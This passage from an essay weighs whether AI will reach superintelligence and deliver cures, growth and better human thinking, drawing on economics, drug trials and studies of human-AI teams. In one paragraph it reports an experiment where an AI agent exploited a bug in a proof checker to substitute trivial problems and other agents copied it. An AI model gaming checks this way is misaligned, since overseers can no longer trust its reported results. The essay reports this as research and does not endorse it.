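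Google DeepMind's account has been less consistent. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. On 29 November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

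Both statements could be true if AI's contribution grew in between, or if it helped to maintain a pace that would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu's is harder to assess because "major factor" is not a measurement. The company released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that these offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the four releases do not amount to four advances in ability. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

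None of this establishes whether k is above or below 1. METR compared one period with another, and a single speed-up is compatible with all three kinds of growth. The index makes k even harder to determine because it has no true zero. Suppose the rate of progress doubles as a model's score rises from 140 to 160. This implies a k of about 5. Subtracting 120 from every score changes nothing about the models, but the same data then imply a k of exactly 1.

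Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. A company that has already doubled its pace could well double it again, and this possibility is serious enough to plan for. But METR's figures are little evidence of whether the acceleration would last through a thousandfold gain.

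### Is there a ceiling near the human level?

Nothing in the theory of intelligence marks the human level as a limit. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its nerve signals travel at most about 100 metres a second. A data centre can use millions of times as much power, and its signals travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. People can also copy a trained AI system with everything it has learned, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. Genewein and colleagues therefore think AI is unlikely to plateau near the human level, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together.

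Chess and Go give some support to this view. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became much stronger than the best human players by learning from games against itself. But those games have exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can practise millions of times entirely in simulation.

A better argument for a ceiling near the human level comes from Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the Google DeepMind report, who suggests that models trained on human writing may be confined to human concepts. Genewein and colleagues think it very improbable that a language model trained only on scientific texts from before Newton, however many, would reason its way to general relativity. They call this possible limit the abstraction barrier.

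The thought experiment seems convincing about a model that only reads, but physicists reached relativity with telescopes, experiments and two more centuries of work as well as reading. AI systems can run experiments too, though these take time. AI has also gone beyond what people had written down. For example, OpenAI's models proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. The proof uses concepts that mathematicians already had, so it does not show that AI can invent a concept as new as Newton's idea of force.

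Some tasks have a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no superintelligence could beat a careful ten-year-old. A superintelligence could beat everyone at chess but could not prove that its play was perfect, because chess has far too many possible games for any computer to search completely.

Chaos limits how far ahead a system can be predicted. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather twice as accurately would then extend the useful forecast by two days, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately would extend it by only 20. A better thinker could design better instruments and models, but each doubling of measurement accuracy would still add only two days.

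Extra computing power also appears to help little with some problems. If each additional item doubles the work of an exhaustive search, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items. Most experts believe that faster exact methods are impossible for NP-hard problems, the best-known class of this kind, although nobody has proved it. However, a delivery company rarely needs the shortest possible route, and good approximations often take little computing time.

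Such limits are therefore a poor guide to what a superintelligence could achieve. Genewein and colleagues point out that we cannot tell from the known limits of physics and mathematics whether it could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. We would need to know which problems lack even good approximate solutions, and theorists know much less about this.

### Four routes and seven obstacles

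Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AI might progress from AGI to ASI, and think several could happen at once:

- **More of the same.** Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these factors give 11, which the report rounds down to 10. Ten such years would increase effective compute ten-billion-fold, but it is unclear how much ability this would buy.
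- **New methods.** Researchers might replace today's neural networks or change how they learn. Such breakthroughs are nearly impossible to predict.
- **Groups of AI systems.** Millions of human-level systems could divide up a problem, as a research institute does. This could work even if no single system ever surpassed a clever person, though copies of one model may lack the variety that makes human teams effective.
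- **Recursive self-improvement.** AI could write better code and design better chips for its successors. It could also produce better training data, as AlphaZero did by playing itself, or form groups of specialists that save resources and reinvest them.

They also list seven obstacles and what might overcome each.

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new material | Simulations and data that AI generates |
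| Resources | Money, chips and energy cannot keep up | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Neural networks | Current methods lack something essential | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more work | Far more AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI cannot form new concepts | Learning from experiments, or large groups |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably score superhuman work | AI that helps to create and run tests |
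| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

They treat the size of each obstacle as an open question. They think harder research would probably slow progress only a little, because they find it implausible that millions of AI researchers would make no difference. They take the evaluation problem more seriously, since a system cannot improve itself for long without a reliable way to tell which changes are improvements.

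In one experiment, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures, and an automated checker marked their proofs. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The number of conjectures marked as proved could therefore rise without any improvement in mathematics.

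Self-improvement may therefore go fastest in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the results easily and reliably. These are also the skills most useful for AI research, so self-improvement could continue even if other abilities lagged behind.

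## Does more intelligence produce the promised results?

AI companies promise cures, discoveries and economic growth, all of which require more than intelligence. A new drug, for example, also requires chemicals, patients, regulatory approval and time. Even if AI improves itself far beyond the human level, the results may arrive much later than the intelligence does, by a delay that varies greatly from task to task.

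### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force with ten planes and five pilots gains a lot from a sixth pilot, but one with ten planes and ten pilots gains very little from an eleventh. Economists would say that the marginal returns to pilots have fallen. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, uses a similar example and suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way. Its marginal returns are how much more of a desired result people get from a little more intelligence when all else stays the same. He lists five factors that could limit progress once intelligence is plentiful:

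- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments cannot start until earlier ones finish.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. A superintelligence might do little better, except by helping to build a bigger accelerator.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
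- People set limits. Laws, habits and governments can slow the spread of things that work, and Amodei's examples include nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
- Nothing can break physical laws, such as the limit on the speed of signals.

Amodei expects these factors to limit AI heavily at first, then less as it finds ways around all of them except the laws of physics. For example, better experiments on cells could replace some experiments on animals. He rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

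Some people expect AI to get round the obstacles much sooner. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one contributor doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. That is fair, but Amodei does not claim that they can't, and the disagreement is about how long overcoming them would take.

### A drug programme with faster thinking

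Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, four for thinking and six for trials. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, that part takes about 15 days and the whole programme takes 6.04 years, which is only 1.66 times as fast as before. Even infinitely fast thinking would save only another 15 days.

| Change | Thinking (years) | Trials (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
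| Thinking 10 times faster | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 1.56 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.04 | 6 | 6.04 | 1.66 |
| The same, with trials half as long | 0.04 | 3 | 3.04 | 3.3 |
| The same, with one year of trials | 0.04 | 1 | 1.04 | 9.6 |
| The same, with no trials | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 250 |

Once thinking is fast, only shorter trials can save much more time, and better thinking might shorten them too. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need large studies to tell whether it is worth taking. As a rule, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients. Drugs that work very well can finish trials and win approval much faster, and Amodei notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. He thinks about a year from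 start to finish is realistic for such drugs, which would make our programme nearly ten times as fast.

But the vaccines were a favourable case, because COVID-19 was spreading so quickly that researchers needed only a few months to see whether vaccinated people caught it less often. A trial of an anti-ageing drug might take decades, unless researchers find a marker in the body that reliably predicts the outcome. Amodei concedes that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within ten years, we might not know it by then.

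AI could also help by avoiding trials of drugs that fail. Suppose a company tests three drugs one after another and only the third works. This takes 30 years, or about 18 if the thinking is 100 times faster. If AI can also pick the right drug first, it takes about 6. Picking the right drug first saves more time in this example than thinking faster does. The company could instead test all three at once, but it would need more money and patients.

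### Can AI compress a century of biology?

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress in 5 to 10 years rests mainly on the discovery of new techniques like genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists make perhaps one such discovery a year, and he thinks they account for more than half of all progress in the field. He also thinks the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold with many more talented researchers.

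His evidence is that a small number of people make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, and that many of the projects had little money. This suggests that skill matters more than luck or resources, although a scientist with one big discovery finds it easier to get a laboratory for the next. He adds that some discoveries could have come years earlier. He says that biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to use it for gene editing.

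This example is weaker than it sounds. Biologists noticed the repeated stretches of DNA now called CRISPR in 1987, but they did not show experimentally that these were part of a bacterial immune system until 2007. The first method for editing genes with CRISPR followed in 2012. A cleverer scientist might have guessed what the repeats were for sooner, but would still have needed the experiments.

Amodei is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, although both are at least a hundredfold speed-up. His reason is that millions of AI researchers could pursue many discoveries at once, but any one discovery may require several experiments in sequence, and a single year is too short for them. That seems right, and it means that a person with a particular disease may wait much longer for a treatment than the overall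 speed-up suggests.

### Mathematics, weather and medicine

AI has progressed faster in fields where people can check results quickly. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for anything in the outside world. AI has now solved famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which it proved in November 2026.

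Weather forecasters learn within days whether they were right, and they can test new methods on decades of records. AFP reported in November 2026 that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are, on average, as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models. The extra day gives a city more time to evacuate, but the forecast does not weaken the storm, and it saves lives only if people act on it.

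Medicine is much slower. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest stage of testing before approval. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so patients may have to wait until 2030.

The table shows how many checks of each kind would fit into ten years, one after another, if checking a proof took an hour.

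| Field | How people check a result | Time for one check | Checks in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Run a proof checker | 1 hour | About 88,000 |
| Weather | Compare the forecast with what happened | 3 days | About 1,200 |
| Medicine | Complete a Phase 3 trial and get approval | 3 to 4 years | 2 or 3 |

Quick checks make AI faster to train as well as to use, because developers can train it on the results. Developers can partly make up for slow checks by running many at once, or by training on past cases. But someone who needs the result of one drug trial to design the next drug still has to wait for it.

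### Solved problems and understanding

A result that is easy to check may not be the one people want most. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solved problems are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

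The proxy used to work well because solving a famous problem usually required new ideas that others could then use. Fermat's Last Theorem has few direct uses, but the methods behind its proof have helped mathematicians prove many other results. An AI proof might contain no such ideas, or people might not bother to look for them. This happened to some extent in 1976, when two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. The program worked through well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians complained that the proof gave them little idea why the theorem was true.

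Mathematicians can study AI's proofs as they study one another's, and they can ask AI to explain them. An engineer who relies on a theorem may only need to know that it is true. The medallists' complaint does not make the proofs less impressive, but it means the number of solved problems could rise much faster than understanding. Medicine has a similar gap between the number of promising molecules and the number of patients who recover.

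### What economic models of bottlenecks predict

How much more AI work would raise a whole economy's output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that output depends equally on AI work and physical work, and that AI work rises a hundredfold while physical work stays the same. In the standard formula, output rises 30-fold if the elasticity is 2, tenfold if it is 1, and only 1.98-fold if it is 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, output could never more than double, however much AI work was added.

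Economists call inputs with an elasticity below 1 gross complements. Some models treat the hardest task as a weak link. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces one of these models, the O-ring model, to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because of a defective seal. Better engines would not have prevented the explosion. Economists have used such models to argue that a few hard tasks could limit the productivity gains from AI.

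Economic models differ on whether bottlenecks would keep limiting growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but growth remains slow because some tasks still require human labour, which improves slowly. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough.

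Bottlenecks can even encourage automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which, when tasks are gross complements, investors put more capital into tasks with little data because those tasks hold back the rest. Automation then spreads until it is complete. If tasks can easily replace one another, investors may prefer those that already have plenty of data, and automation may stay confined to them. This seems a good reason not to treat today's bottlenecks as permanent. But some kinds of data are easier to buy than others. More money can add patients to a trial, but researchers studying ageing still have to wait for those patients to age.

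*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a bottleneck more strictly. If a task is a bottleneck, output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that task, or the value of doing a little more of it, also does. People may keep doing such a task when computing power is limited simply because automating it costs too much. Even with unlimited computing power, human work remains necessary if machines cannot do some essential physical task at any price.

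AI can have a large effect even in models with a bottleneck like this. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so it takes more than 20 years to double. If AI doubled output in ten years and growth then stopped, that would still be one of the largest economic changes in history, though far smaller than a hundredfold increase in AI's work might suggest. People might not share the gains equally. In *Data-Driven Automation*, a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital when tasks are gross complements or weak substitutes.

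### From invention to everyday use

Even after AI finds a good solution, people have to turn it into a product and change how they work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this will take decades, as it did with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

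Progress is also slow where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero took hours to learn chess by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because engineers could not let them learn freely from crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its success in testing came from cases that doctors had already spotted.

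In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI's effects would be gradual even if its abilities kept growing rapidly. They find that AI usually speeds up parts of a job that were not bottlenecks, and that in fields such as law, competition can cancel out the gains. If lawyers on both sides write twice as many documents, their clients may be no better off.

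The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor object that surveys like this combine very different uses. In one by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI in some way, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. These figures have probably risen a good deal since 2024, but the number of people who use AI is still a poor measure of how much it has changed their work.

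The AI Futures Project argues more convincingly that AI can matter without spreading through the whole economy. It expects the most important users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the companies can adopt their own models immediately. This supports the warnings about AI better than the promises, because a few early users could be enough to make AI dangerous, while a benefit such as a cure has to reach patients.

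The AI Futures Project also doubts that learning from the real world has to be slow. Some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so a better AI might learn quickly too. The basic point is sound, although a teenager has already spent 16 years learning how people and objects move.

However, a company whose cars have learned to drive safely still has to show that they are safe. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. The company's cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that they were no worse. If each car drives 100,000 miles a year, this would take 30 years with 100 cars, but less than four months with 10,000. For the test to be that quick, a regulator would have to allow 10,000 cars onto the roads before they had been shown to be safe.

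Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's evidence from Anthropic makes this concession more important than it was in 2025, but self-improving AI still has to wait for regulators and drug trials.

### Do people just assume that superintelligence would be valuable?

In *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, the philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha accepts that human-level AI could be useful, for example by taking over dangerous work. But she finds very little explanation of how superhuman abilities would solve problems such as poverty or climate change.

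She argues that more intelligence is not always better, since extra abilities can increase an animal's energy needs or give it more information than it has time to use. A system with the greatest possible intelligence might need so much computation that its advice on climate change would come too late. A more limited system would be faster, but it might lack an ability the problem requires.

This dilemma is not very convincing. The companies don't promise the greatest possible intelligence, and a system that could not tell which information mattered would hardly count as superintelligent. Limited systems have already solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for over a century. But such abilities may not carry over to poverty, where a proposed solution can't be checked by software the way a proof can.

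Her argument about coordination is stronger. Climate change is hard to stop because many countries and companies would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to work, arrive in time and be morally acceptable to everyone, and she points out that no such solution may exist. Requiring everyone to accept it seems too strict, since even vaccination would fail that test, but a plan that most governments reject will not achieve much, however clever it is.

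Proponents can answer that an invention may change what is in people's interest. Suppose clean electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour and electricity from coal costs $60. Each country saves money by burning coal and hoping that others will cut their emissions. If AI helps engineers reduce the cost of clean electricity to $40, countries will have a reason to switch even without a treaty. Cheaper technology won't resolve the conflict when two countries want the same piece of land.

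AI might also persuade people to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This counts somewhat against the prediction, although Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that people often give to charity willingly.

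The AI Futures Project suggests that AI companies could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. That might speed up drug approvals, but people who warn about superintelligence fear a machine that can talk officials out of their safety rules.

De Villiers-Botha argues mainly against the idea that the world should accept serious harm now in the hope that superintelligence will repair it later. In 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that we should commit fully to data centres because we would never meet our climate goals anyway. She considers this an unacceptable gamble, because the emissions are certain and the solution is not. This is a good objection to Schmidt's plan, but a weaker one to building AI with clean power.

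### Does intelligence help a species survive?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, raises a more basic doubt about whether intelligence helps a species survive. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have existed for 450 million without general intelligence. An asteroid strike 66 million years ago wiped out about 76% of species. Being small, eating a varied diet and living in burrows or water helped animals survive, but there is no evidence that intelligence did. Klotz also cites a study that found a higher risk of extinction among mammals with larger brains, which take longer to raise their young.

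Humans have also invented ways to destroy themselves, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Klotz argues that no survival strategy other than intelligence threatens the species that uses it, and calls this the existential risk paradox. He thinks that even an AI with the right goals would bring the same danger, because anyone who can greatly change the world can also change it in ways they did not foresee.

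The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because horseshoe crabs are a group of species, and the living species are much younger than the group. Another problem, which Klotz acknowledges, is that we notice the groups that lasted and forget the many unintelligent ones that died out. Traits other than intelligence may also endanger the organisms that have them. Cyanobacteria, one of his examples of success, filled the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago, and some scientists think this set off an ice age that nearly froze the whole planet.

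Klotz thinks the best objection is that intelligence can also prevent extinction. Dinosaurs could do nothing about an asteroid, but in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. He replies that no intelligent species has yet prevented its own extinction, and that people seem to create new dangers faster than they learn to control them.

The drug programme shows how AI could make that worse. Six of its ten years go on trials that protect patients. A terrorist who wanted to release a virus would skip the trials and need no one's approval, though making the virus would still take skill and laboratory work. Faster thinking could therefore speed up an attack more than it speeds up the vaccine, unless governments prepare defences in advance.

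## Does AI improve human thinking?

AI could cure diseases and solve famous problems without making anyone think better. Researchers can already test the separate promise that it will make each person more capable, as in Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence". They have found that people usually do better work with AI than without it. But AI alone often does better than a person working with it, and people who let it do their practice for them tend to learn less.

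### Augmentation, enhancement and the extended mind

The promise that computers will improve human thinking goes back at least to *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report by the American engineer Douglas Engelbart. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), a version published the next year, defines augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as well as they need to, and solve it. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a person and the tools, concepts and methods they use. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and timed how long it took to write with it. If every pencil had been that clumsy, people would have written much less, and might have thought differently too.

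In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom (2008) defined cognitive enhancement as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities by improving "internal or external information processing systems". These capacities include perception, attention, memory and reasoning. The definition is broad enough to include both schooling, which does improve useful skills, and a shopping list. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) discuss methods as different as education, drugs and computer software.

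Some philosophers would say that a list can literally be part of someone's mind. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. They argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does the job that memory does for other people. The philosopher Brie Gertler explains that, by similar reasoning, a calculator someone always carries and consistently uses may be part of her thinking.

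If this is right, giving someone a permanent AI assistant could make them more intelligent. But Otto's notebook contains things he already accepted as true when he wrote them down, whereas a chatbot's answers are mostly new to the person who asks. Using a chatbot therefore seems more like asking a well-informed friend, and we don't usually credit people with everything their friends know. Clark and Chalmers would not rule out doing so, since they thought one person's mind could sometimes extend into another's.

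### Brain–computer interfaces

Engelbart noted that people take in information and act on the world through limited sensory and motor channels. A brain–computer interface could widen both by connecting the brain directly to a machine. The merger with computers that Kurzweil forecasts would presumably need something of this kind.

As of 2026, brain implants mainly restore abilities that people have lost. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported on an implant for a man who could no longer speak clearly because of motor neurone disease. It turned his attempted speech into text at about 32 words a minute, with about 97% of the words correct. This was a huge improvement for him, but ordinary conversation is about five times as fast. Neuralink's first user, who is paralysed below the shoulders, has used his implant since 2024 to control a computer cursor, which most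 people can do by hand.

Memory implants come closer to enhancement. In 2018, researchers stimulated the brains of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, and the patients' scores on a memory task rose by about 35%. But epilepsy often damages memory, so this may have been restoration too. Nobody has yet shown that an implant makes a healthy person reason better, and the risks of brain surgery make it hard to justify testing one on healthy people. A faster connection to an AI would help only if the user could understand its output faster, and people usually read a difficult proof slowly because the reasoning takes time to follow.

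### Three measures of improvement

For now, the promise depends mostly on software that people use through a screen. Suppose a doctor finds 70 out of 100 tumours alone and 80 with AI, while the AI alone would find 90. Suppose also that after a year of using the AI, the doctor finds only 65 without it.

| Measure | Comparison | Result for this doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted performance | With AI, against without it | 80 against 70 |
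| Complementarity | With AI, against the better of the two alone | 80 against 90 |
| Retained skill | Later without AI, against before | 65 against 70 |

AI has improved this doctor's work but weakened the doctor's own skill, and the hospital would find more tumours if the AI worked without the doctor. An advertisement that mentioned only the improvement in the doctor's work would still be true.

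*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity in prediction tasks as a person and an AI making less error together than either would alone. The pair can give an answer that neither had proposed.

Retained skill is the hardest of the three to study. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the largest records of AI use contain millions of conversations but nothing about what users learned. Most experiments that do measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

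### How well do people do with AI?

Breast cancer screening provides some of the best evidence that AI improves people's work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, the AI estimated each woman's risk and sent her scan to one radiologist or two, according to Lund University. It also marked suspicious areas.

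The screening programme with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so the extra detections did not come from calling more women back. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76. This difference of about 11 cancers among 53,000 women could easily be chance. Interim results had shown that radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings with AI.

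The patients clearly benefited. But the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, and nobody tested whether the radiologists later read scans better or worse without it. Part of the benefit may have come from giving the riskiest scans more attention, which would not require any radiologist to think better.

Novices in a biology laboratory gained much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of building a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Neither group received instructions on how to do the work. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

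With only nine successes, the trial could not detect even quite a large effect. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely across all the tasks, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

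These results are rather modest given how well the models had done on written biology tests. The AI often suggested incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette. Over the weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. Newer models might help more, but people would still have to do the physical lab work themselves.

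### Do people add anything to the AI?

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with AI systems older than today's chatbots. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments the combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

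The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The pattern is the same. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

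That last figure comes from only 54 experiments, and leaving out the eight most unusual ones reduces it to 0.20. The experiments also vary widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. But it is striking that two analyses of such different systems agree.

A person who checks an AI's answers can make them worse. Suppose the AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. If the person corrects half of the 10 errors but also changes a tenth of the 90 right answers to wrong ones, 86 answers end up correct. If the AI gets 98 right, correcting half of its errors gains only one answer, so a checker who wrongly overrules it just twice does more harm than good. As AI improves, people have to become much better at judging when to leave its answers alone.

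*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using AI with experts and with AI alone, on written and computer-based tasks. On a virology test, the novices with AI scored 27.7%, better than the experts' 22.2%. But on most of the benchmarks that allowed the comparison, the best AI alone did better than novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, for example, AI alone scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for novices with AI.

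There are exceptions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a standard algorithm recommended how much stock to order, a language model revised the recommendation, and a person made the final decision. These teams did about 10% better than the best result without such collaboration. In the novice study, people with AI scored 27.8% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, while the best model alone scored 21.1%.

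Such advantages may not last. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs are now so strong that most players would only make the programs' moves worse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on the full Humanity's Last Exam in November 2026. Novices using that model would also do better than the earlier novices, but they would have fewer errors to correct.

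Dividing the work between a person and an AI may be better than having the person check everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although these comparisons cannot show that the division caused the improvement. It makes sense for each to do what it does best, but someone who always hands over the same part of a job stops practising it.

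### What can people do afterwards?

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large tests of what students learn from AI, at a school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* covers nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms, who had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with only books and notes, another with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and the rest with GPT Tutor, a version that gave hints designed with the help of teachers.

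Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in the following exam, which everyone took without AI. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and largely avoided the drop in exam scores, but they did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised without AI. Practice scores were therefore a very poor guide to how much pupils had learned.

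Using AI for a quarter of an hour can affect how people perform without it afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems, some with GPT-5 and some without, then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI got 57% right, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped 20% instead of 11%. The comparison was unfair because AI had helped some weak participants meet an entry requirement that excluded weak participants from the other group. A second experiment used a separate test of ability to fix this, and the gap in correct answers shrank, with 71% for the AI group and 77% for the others. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

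So the effect is probably real, but smaller than the first experiment suggests. The participants had no reason to learn fractions, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. Some may have been annoyed to lose the AI halfway through. Liu and colleagues did not test how long the effect lasts.

The best-known warning for experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. They found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

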